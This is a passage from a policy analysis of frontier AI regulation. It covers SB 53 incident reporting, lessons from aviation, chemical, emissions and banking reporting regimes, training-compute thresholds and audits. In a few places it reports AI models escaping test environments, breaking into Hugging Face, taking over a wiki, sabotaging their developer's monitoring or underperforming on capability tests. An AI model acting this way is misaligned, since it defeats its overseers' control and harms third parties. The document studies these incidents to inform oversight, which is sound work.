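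OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defines serious incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

OpenAI's proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which had just embarrassed the company, without anyone having to prove deception or a greater risk of catastrophe. The word "could" might also bring in some near misses. But the definition fits other kinds of incident less well. It would probably exclude the wiki case, since the agents had taken over an abandoned site and nobody has reported that they obtained confidential information. It would probably also exclude a model that sabotaged its own developer's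 monitoring but never touched another company's systems.

Arnold and Llerena would define a reportable event by what officials could learn from it. A company would report AI behaviour that was unexpected, that revealed advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or that exposed a security failure. They accept that a wider duty to report would produce more reports, and suggest limiting the extra work by asking for a simple notice at first and a full account after the company has dealt with the emergency. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

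OpenAI asked for the changes in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico doubted that there was time to pass them. Mission Local's account of 9 September, after the session had ended, mentions no amendment. The governor's office told the site that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the annual review the law requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law applies to. The legislature would have to decide separately to change what those companies must report.

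### Did voluntary disclosure work?

The public learned about the Hugging Face break-in, and who was behind it, within days, and SB 53 played no part in that. OpenAI told the Commission before making its own announcement, then let outside researchers examine part of what had happened. Anthropic's disclosure is even stronger evidence for voluntary reporting, because the company searched its own records for accidents and published what it found. A strict legal duty to report incidents on discovery would not have produced this information sooner, because Anthropic discovered the accidents only by searching for them.

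But the public knows only about the accidents that a company chose to reveal or an outsider found. Before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Hugging Face had already described the attack publicly, and OpenAI had to expect that someone would trace it. Staying silent is much safer for a company when no outsider has noticed the accident. If companies think this way, the incidents they reveal will mostly have left traces on other people's computers. That is true of nearly all the known cases, including one that OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, in which an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Accidents that spread outside the company are also more serious, which could explain part of the pattern.

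In July, KQED wrote that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers did not necessarily mean that nothing had happened at those companies. Meta's disclosure followed within weeks, so it would be reckless to assume that the others had nothing to find.

Voluntary disclosure also lets a company decide how much to tell. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation of the incident had worked. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, which discourages further disclosure.

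The evidence favours the more sceptical interpretation. Voluntary disclosure gave the public an important account of accidents that SB 53 would have missed, but neither voluntary disclosure nor SB 53 can show how many accidents there were. The law's narrow definition would also miss such accidents at a company more secretive than OpenAI. A better law would need to cover models before release and require developers to search their own records, as Anthropic did.

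California's first official figures will come from an annual report that Cal OES must produce from 1 January 2027, with anonymised, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the office's reading of the law, the Hugging Face break-in does not belong in that report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A report that lists no incidents would not settle this, because companies might have had none to report or might have failed to report them.

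## What makes people report accidents

California's difficulty in finding out about AI accidents is an old problem. Aviation, the chemical industry and banking have run reporting systems for decades, and these systems are very different in what they offer people for reporting and in the penalties people face for not reporting.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) notes that no system existed for warning other pilots.

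The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, but most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust partly to an earlier study of near-collisions, whose participants believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they supplied. In 1976 the FAA transferred the programme to NASA, which could not punish pilots, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

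The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the legal terms, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff handle a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still attached.
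3. If it reveals a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix the problem, without identifying the reporter.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then removes all identifying information, returns the slip bearing the reporter's name as a receipt, and destroys the original.
5. Reports that have received a full analysis go into a public database.

A pilot who has broken a rule can use the receipt as protection. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The pilot must have reported the violation within 10 days and had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

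### What the aviation reports achieved

NASA received 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter and sent out 130 alerts. Billings, who managed the project, recorded 108 responses from the FAA and others, who said in 70 of them that action was under way. NASA has since received more than 2.3 million reports and usually receives more than 10,000 a month.

Some of the fixes are easy to trace to reports. Controllers at Las Vegas had been directing small aircraft at 3,500 feet through an area with a minimum safe altitude of 4,800 feet. After a second pilot reported this, NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA also says its reports contributed to a 1981 rule that restricts distractions in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

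NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. In 1979 the FAA's regional directors said they had learned nothing significant from it. But the FAA was then trying to weaken the immunity the system offered, and much of the favourable evidence in Eisenbraun's account comes from pilots' and controllers' groups whose members benefited from that immunity.

Reading the reports takes a lot of skilled work. InvestigateWest, a news organisation, once reported that staff fully processed only about 20% of them and that funding had been flat since 1997. NASA has no authority to fix a runway or rewrite a procedure, so even an excellent report leads to a fix only if the FAA or an airport acts on it.

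### Why immunity depends on penalties

Pilots value a promise not to suspend their licences only because the FAA can suspend them, so the voluntary reporting system depends on a binding one. Since 1979 a federal regulation has also barred the FAA from using the reports in disciplinary cases, except reports of crimes or accidents, so pilots don't have to rely on the agency's goodwill.

Experience with two FAA schemes suggests that pilots wanted both protection from punishment and a recipient they trusted. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near-collisions. It withdrew immunity after about a year, and then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme. The 1975 programme offered immunity but left the FAA in charge of the reports, and that did not work either.

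Immunity can also block enforcement. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in 1979, said that in 1976 and 1977 it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. At the time, a single report protected everyone involved in the incident.

Bond wanted to end the immunity altogether. After protests from the industry and Congress, he accepted a compromise that protected only the person who filed and let the FAA record the violation. Eisenbraun feared that this might discourage reports or change their character. But reports rose from roughly 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to 106,087 in 2023, so the narrower immunity has evidently been enough to keep people reporting.

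Federal rules require aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of any accident. They must do the same for certain incidents that may hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls.

### A chemical reporting rule that took 29 years

In 1990 Congress created the US Chemical Safety Board to investigate serious chemical accidents and told it to write a rule requiring companies to report them. The board did not open until 1998, and it then learned of accidents from news reports and a federal hotline for chemical spills. Official reviewers urged it to write the rule in 2004 and 2008, and in 2009 it asked the public for ideas and received 27 comments, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020). It then took no further action on the rule for a decade.

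The environmental group Air Alliance Houston and others sued. In February 2019 a federal judge gave the board 12 months to finish the rule and called the delay "an egregious abdication of a statutory obligation", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Expect New Chemical Safety Board Reporting Regs By Fall*. The rule took effect in March 2020. Congress had given the board a binding duty, but for most of those years nobody enforced it.

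Mandatory reporting of cyberattacks has been similarly delayed. A 2022 law required the US cybersecurity agency to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents, with a final rule due by October 2025. Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the agency sent its final version to the White House for review a year after that deadline. Many commenters on the draft had asked for a narrower rule.

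The chemical rule has a clear trigger. Spencer Fane (2020), a law firm, summarises it as an accidental release that causes a death, an inpatient hospital admission or at least $1 million in property damage. The plant must report within eight hours but can leave out many details it does not yet know. The board expected a report to take about 15 minutes.

The Chemical Safety Board also expected about 200 reports a year, based on its own records of earlier accidents. By December 2025 it had received 586, or about 100 a year, of which 321 involved serious injuries and 90 involved deaths, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* (Gross, 2026) describes an analysis that found releases that hurt or killed people had risen by nearly 50% in recent years, which suggests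 that the shortfall isn't due to fewer accidents. Many plants have probably failed to report, whether from ignorance or choice.

The board began publishing summaries of the reported accidents in January 2025. The fourth volume covers 13 accidents that together caused two deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Chemical Safety Board (2026). The companies investigated these accidents themselves. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Publishes Volume 4 of Their Incident Reports Series* (2026) describes the results as useful but below the board's own technical standards, and notes that readers have to work out the lessons themselves.

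### Publishing every plant's emissions

The Toxics Release Inventory, which researchers used to test Responsible Care, relies on publicity instead of confidentiality. The EPA publishes each plant's figures every year. A plant has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a set amount of it. The law that created the inventory does not limit emissions.

James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day in June 1989 when the agency first released the data. In 1997 Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

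Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. The inventory can't account for all of that decline, since Congress also tightened the limits on air pollution in 1990.

Some of the reported decline may not have happened. Plants can estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and lower estimates bring better press coverage. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reported figures with readings from government air monitors. The readings did not always show the large drops that plants reported, and the pattern of digits in the reports for lead and nitric acid suggested that companies had not reported accurately. In 2008, Lori Bennear calculated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that stopped reporting because they fell below the reporting threshold, though they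 were still polluting.

Requiring companies to publish their emissions can therefore change what they do, even without a limit on emissions. But it also gives them a reason to understate them, so someone needs to check the published figures against independent measurements.

### When banks report too much

Unlike chemical plants, banks have an incentive to report too much. US banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, usually within 30 days. The law protects a bank from being sued by the customer it reports, but a bank that fails to report can face large penalties. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its controls against money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion, and no bank has paid a comparable amount for filing a useless report.

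The economist Előd Takáts explained the result in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank cannot be sure which transactions involve dirty money. Suppose it thinks a transaction has probability q of being money laundering, and that a report costs it r. If the bank stays silent about a real launderer, the authorities later discover this with probability p and impose a fine F, as in the compliance condition. A bank that cares only about money then reports whenever

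q > r/(pF).

A higher fine makes it worthwhile for a bank to report less suspicious transactions. In an invented example, a report costs $100, p is 1% and the fine is $1 million, so the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being money laundering. It handles 100 transactions that each have a 20% chance and 9,900 that each have a 0.5% chance. It reports only the first 100. Investigators have time for 100 cases, so they catch about 20 launderers.

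Now the government raises the fine to $10 million. The bank's threshold falls to 0.1%, so it reports all 10,000 transactions. If the reports look alike, investigators who pick 100 of them will on average catch fewer than one launderer. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $1,000 would raise the threshold to 1.1%, and the bank would go back to reporting only the 100 most suspicious transactions.

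FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their reports. The banks would like to file fewer reports, and the figure excludes investigators who search the database without contacting the bank. From a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, GAO estimated in 2020 that 72% of staff working on investigations had used bank reports in the previous few years. The reports are therefore still useful despite their volume, partly because investigators can search them by name. Reports of a new kind of accident are harder to find this way because nobody knows in advance what to search for.

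### Which events suit a mandate

| System | Must people report? | What the reporter gains | What silence risks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | No | Confidentiality and usually no fine or suspension | Punishment if the FAA finds out another way | Cannot show how common a hazard is |
| Chemical Safety Board rule | Yes, after death, hospital admission or $1 million in damage | Nothing | Enforcement by the EPA | About half the expected reports |
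| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, every year | Nothing, and sometimes bad publicity | Fines | Flattering estimates |
| Suspicious activity reports | Yes | Protection from customers' lawsuits | Very large fines | Too many weak reports |

A legal duty to report works best for events that are serious and easy to recognise. A plant manager knows whether an ambulance took someone to hospital, and an inspector can check. Often only the person who made the mistake knows about a near miss, so threatening a penalty for not reporting has little effect, but offering protection may persuade them to report it.

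The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential report on medical errors, recommended this division for US hospitals. It called for mandatory reporting of deaths and serious injuries, with the findings made public, and a separate voluntary system for near misses, whose reports would be legally protected from use in lawsuits. It argued that it is hard for a single system to both hold hospitals to account and get candid information from them.

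Neither kind of system works without people to read the reports. Colorado's compulsory scheme for hospitals received only 17 reports in its first two years, while New York's received about 20,000 a year. But few states had the money or expertise to look for general trends. The Health Care Blog's *Another Look* (2009) argued that medicine had been wrong to copy aviation's incident reporting so unquestioningly.

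### An AI accident that hurts nobody

If a reporting rule covers only accidents that cause harm, an AI model that escapes and injures no one counts as a near miss. A rule like the chemical one would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and SB 53 did not. Leaving such events entirely to voluntary reports would be a mistake, because a law can define an event clearly without mentioning harm. Aviation law requires notice of a fire in flight even if the crew puts it out, and the Toxics Release Inventory requires facilities to report how many pounds of chemicals they release, whether or not anyone gets sick.

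An AI law could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside its test environment. A developer could usually tell from its logs whether this had happened, without first deciding whether the model had been deceptive or how much the risk of catastrophe had grown.

Other warning signs are harder to define. A model might try to escape and fail, or an engineer might notice that a monitor had been switched off for a week. Heavy fines for failing to report every such event could put developers in the same position as the banks. Their automated monitors can flag huge numbers of odd actions, and the safest course would be to forward them all. A voluntary channel would let engineers report only the few that taught them something. If six developers each sent 100 reports a month, the total would be 7,200 a year, fewer than NASA received in February 2026.

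Someone would also need the power to act on the reports. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks identified through AI incident reports, perhaps without new AI-specific powers.

### Anonymity for a handful of companies

Copying NASA's confidentiality would be much harder. Before aviation groups agreed to take part in 1976, they had NASA remove the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from its database. A report about a misread runway sign remains useful without those details, and thousands of pilots could have written it. A report that an AI model had escaped through a flaw in a particular testing tool might point to one of only a few companies. Removing enough detail to hide the developer could also remove what other developers need to fix the flaw.

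Individual employees would be somewhat easier to protect, since a large developer has many engineers. But if only four people worked on the test, their manager could probably guess who wrote the report. The recipient could wait until several companies had reported similar problems and then publish the common lesson, though this would delay the warning. In an emergency, it would have to warn other developers at once and accept that they might identify the source.

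Developers would also need to trust whoever receives their reports. CAISI is a little like NASA in that it cannot fine them. But after the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic, a developer might hesitate to report a weakness in its own model to any federal agency unless the law limited how the government could use the report.

Immunity from fines would not be much of an incentive either, because California's fines are trivial for a frontier developer, whereas a pilot who loses a licence loses a livelihood. Developers would probably value protection from lawsuits far more. If that protection covered only the report, as the Institute of Medicine proposed for hospitals, victims could still sue using other evidence. Full immunity from damages would bring in more reports, but it would also remove one of the few financial threats large enough to make a developer careful.

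## Counting the computing power used in training

Laws that require developers to report incidents or test their models usually determine which developers are covered by the computing power used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Bommasani and colleagues describe such thresholds as often imperfect but necessary.

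A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and they cost so much that a high threshold exempts small companies. Outsiders such as cloud companies can potentially check how much compute was used without seeing the model, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025).

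### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. A language model reads its training text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, or model weight: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

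The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips N by the time they run in seconds L, their peak speed H and their utilisation U, the share of that speed they actually reach:

C = N × L × H × U.

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The total is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

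Both examples used more than ten times the EU threshold. Both also exceed California's threshold, the second by only 4%. Roughly speaking, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. With that margin, the second run could have used anything from 0.73 to 1.35 × 10^26 operations, which could put it above or below California's threshold. California's law, SB 53, doesn't specify how to estimate computing power or what margin of error is acceptable.

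The short formula can also give a badly wrong total if it is applied to the wrong parameter count. The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting 37 billion parameters gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold, while counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, far above it. DeepSeek also reported 2.8 million chip-hours, too few to reach the larger total even with the chips running at full speed.

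Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates to allow this kind of cross-check. In 23 cases where both were available, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

### What belongs in the total

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training, the first long run on a huge body of text, took 90–99% of a model's training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. It hardly mattered then how anyone counted the rest, but newer training methods have made it matter much more.

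In reinforcement learning, making attempts at a task can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself and used about 540 times as many operations to generate a move as to train on it. The Commission has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but its general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, so both the attempts and the learning should count.

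The table compares the Commission's guidelines with the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, the industry body's advice to developers.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Operations at different numerical precision | Count equally | Count equally |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Leave out, except discarded synthetic data | Leave out |
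| Reinforcement learning | Count, but not the training of separate models that score the attempts | No rule |
| Synthetic data, written by a model | Count, unless the data are public | No rule |
| Distillation, training a small model on a larger one's output | Leave out the larger model's training | No rule |
| Fine-tuning by another company | New duties above a third of the original compute | No rule |
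| Running the finished model | Leave out | No rule |

The two agree on the older questions, and the Forum has no rules for most of the newer ones.

The rules on synthetic data and distillation can produce odd results. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by its own 500-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 3 × 10^24 operations. Generating the text takes two operations per parameter for each token, or another 10^25. The total is 1.3 × 10^25, which puts the small model over the EU threshold. If the developer made the text public, the operations used to generate it would no longer count, and the same model would fall well below the threshold. The large model's training doesn't count in either case, though much of the small model's ability comes from it.

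New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from frontier models. The amended law dropped that provision and a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

When one company fine-tunes another's model, the Commission generally treats it as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 1.2 × 10^26 model above, a third is 4 × 10^25, four times the EU threshold. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach this level. But a little extra training can change a model considerably. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after further training with about 2% of the original compute. SB 53 counts the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning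 that a developer applies to an earlier model, with no minimum share.

Models also tend to do better on hard problems when they use more compute on each answer. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out of the training total because users choose how much to use after release. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats it as a possible loophole, along with fine-tuning, reusing existing models through distillation, and enlarging a trained model.

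Agreeing how to count is partly a coordination game. Every developer benefits from a common method, and the Commission and the Forum reached the same answers on several points without a law requiring them to (the Commission's guidelines do not bind providers). The newer items look more like the bargaining Fearon described, because a developer that relies heavily on distillation gains if nobody counts it. The Forum also recommends that developers report only the best version of each model in a fixed period, such as six months, which would mean much less paperwork for its members.

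### Who has had to declare

A common counting method does not oblige developers to report how much computing power they use. The US government first required such reports in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

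Companies also had to report the location of any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about a month.

The department collected some information in early 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the rule was final, so the duty lasted less than 15 months. A statute would have been much harder to remove, though it would also have been harder to pass.

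The EU's duty to notify began in August 2025. The Commission expects a developer to estimate total training compute before its main training run, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The developer must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it calculated it. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for that argument.

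In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the requests of 24 August 2026 showed that the AI Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best chance of learning about an undeclared training run. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July.

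The American state laws set a compute threshold but require very little accounting of compute. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers to publish a new model's release date and supported languages, among other details, but not its training compute. Each developer works out for itself whether the law applies. California's annual review of its definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, must consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers it.

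### What outsiders can work out

Some developers publish enough information for anyone to calculate the computing power used in training. Meta disclosed that the largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI withheld the training compute of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. A company that releases its model's weights reveals less by disclosing compute, since anyone can already count the parameters.

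Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of training compute estimates for models whose developers report no figure. It prefers to calculate the number of operations from a model's design and data, because estimates based on hardware usually need more assumptions. If a developer is secretive, Epoch may lack the information for either method.

Suppose an outsider could be wrong by a factor of two about the number of chips and by another factor of two about the training time. If the outsider's estimate were 2 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold. If the estimate were 5 × 10^26, the true figure would still be above every threshold in force. Outsiders can therefore identify the leaders fairly reliably but can't settle borderline cases.

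They also work only for models that outsiders know about. Denain and Wu, drawing on evidence from the stock market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, stress that companies also use compute before the final training run, on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Several of the accidents of 2026 involved unreleased models, which no public database would have included at the time.

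### What LIBOR shows about self-reported figures

For decades, lenders around the world set interest rates using the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, which was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. The banks themselves reported the figures used to calculate it. By 2012, LIBOR helped determine payments on contracts worth at least $300 trillion.

Each morning, a panel of banks submitted the rate at which each thought it could borrow. The US dollar panel had 16 banks for much of the period. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. A bank did not need to have borrowed anything that day, so nobody could easily prove a submission wrong.

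Dropping the extremes did not stop manipulation. Suppose a bank in the middle group cut its submission from 3.04% to 2.95%, and the highest of the four excluded low submissions was 3.00%. The 3.00% submission would replace the bank's in the average, and LIBOR would fall by 0.005 percentage points (0.04 divided by eight). A trader at the bank with a $100 billion position that gained from lower rates would make about $1.25 million over three months.

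Traders did ask colleagues to adjust submissions in this way. Banks had a second reason to submit low rates during the 2008 financial crisis, because the submissions were public and a high one suggested that other banks thought the submitter might fail. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million, and other banks paid far more in later settlements.

Britain began regulating the submission of LIBOR rates in April 2013, and knowingly making a false submission became a crime. A new administrator took over from the bankers' trade association, and individual submissions stayed confidential for three months so that banks would have less reason to submit low rates to look financially stronger.

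Legal penalties for lying could not supply the transactions that banks needed as evidence for their rates. In 2017 Britain's financial regulator said that for one version of LIBOR, the panel banks had made only 15 suitable transactions in all of 2016. Regulators therefore moved the markets to other rates. The main American replacement is calculated from actual overnight loans worth more than $1 trillion a day. The last panel of banks stopped submitting dollar rates in June 2023.

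Compute is easier to check than LIBOR was, because a training run leaves billing records, activity logs and electricity bills. But as Erben and colleagues point out, most of those records belong to the developer or its cloud provider, which may be part of the same company. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU cannot easily enforce its laws there.

The temptation to misreport is also limited mainly to developers just above the threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 could get under it by choosing a convenient estimate, and would save itself a lot of work, but one at 5 × 10^26 could hardly claim to be under it. The AI Office should probably look hardest at declarations just below the threshold, and at companies that would be expected to be near it but have declared nothing.

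### Counting chips instead of operations

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so a government could also track the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt large training runs worldwide. The measures they list are a global register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks and limits built into the chips. They accept that some of the technology is not ready.

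Export controls are the main policy already in force. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. It currently measures a chip's performance by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each operation, so higher-precision operations count for more, whereas the training thresholds count all operations equally.

Smugglers evade the controls, and the rules change often. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that would have extended licensing to most of the world and to the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the framework. In December 2025 Trump announced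 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

A company can avoid chip controls by renting chips abroad. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any that train large models. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. Congress was still considering a bill on remote access to chips in mid-2026.

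Location checks would make smuggling harder. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require these checks on exported chips, but it had not become law by the end of that year. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install, but smugglers would presumably not install it.

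Even a perfect register of chips would show only who had them and where. Finding out whether the chips were being used to train a model or to serve customers would require access to the data centre or to records of its workload. The same problem arises in agreements between states.

### Compute as a weakening sign of danger

Counting compute more accurately would not help much if compute stopped predicting which models are dangerous. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that it was already an unreliable predictor, since smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that fixed thresholds would soon go out of date.

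Moonshot's Kimi models support her argument. The company's figures for the original Kimi K2, released in 2025, imply about 3 × 10^24 operations of pre-training, less than a third of the EU threshold. A later version, Kimi K2.7, reproduced the exploit that led the US government to restrict Fable 5. Further training had added to the total by then, but a model with these abilities may need far less compute than the threshold at which the American state laws apply.

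In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 10^25 in a little over two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models with the same abilities.

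Regulators' workload is a reason to set the threshold higher. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The AI Office could not examine that many closely. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with reviews twice a year. That would suit a regulator that wants early warning of new abilities, but it would not address models with known dangerous abilities becoming cheaper to train.

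The EU partly addresses this problem because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. The American state laws give regulators no such power. California would not require a safety framework or incident reports from a developer that reached dangerous abilities with 5 × 10^25 operations.

The alternatives to counting compute also have problems. Regulators would have to keep adjusting a threshold based on cost as computing gets cheaper, and companies can argue about which costs to include. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and a developer can train a model to do badly on them. Compute remains useful for deciding which models to test first, as long as regulators can also test the ones it misses.

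## Auditing what developers say about themselves

Much of what outsiders know about frontier AI comes from the developers themselves. They estimate their own training compute, decide whether an accident is reportable and announce that they have followed their safety frameworks. An audit is meant to check whether such statements are true. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers. According to Fortune (2026), it was founded on the idea that AI companies should not evaluate their own work. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

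### What an auditor would check

Suppose a developer says it tested whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons, found the risk acceptable and released the model with filters. An auditor would want to know whether the developer had followed its own framework. Dated records should show that it ran the tests before the launch, on the version customers received, and that whoever approved the launch had seen the results.

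The auditor would also check that the published results are accurate. It could repeat some of the tests on a saved copy of the model and ask for the results of every test, including those the developer left out. An accurate report on four reassuring tests can still mislead readers if a fifth, unreported test went badly.

Security and internal controls need a different kind of check. An auditor might try to copy the model's weights from an ordinary employee's account, or trigger a monitoring alert and time the response.

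*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The audits would examine the whole company instead of one model at a time, partly because a model can cause harm without being released, as happened six months later in the break-in at Hugging Face. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower review that would check only whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Such a review would be cheaper, but a company with a vague framework could pass it easily. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards to check against and strong incentives to comply.

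### How much an auditor can see

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the developer lets it see.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the developer's statements are complete and consistent | Whether they are true |
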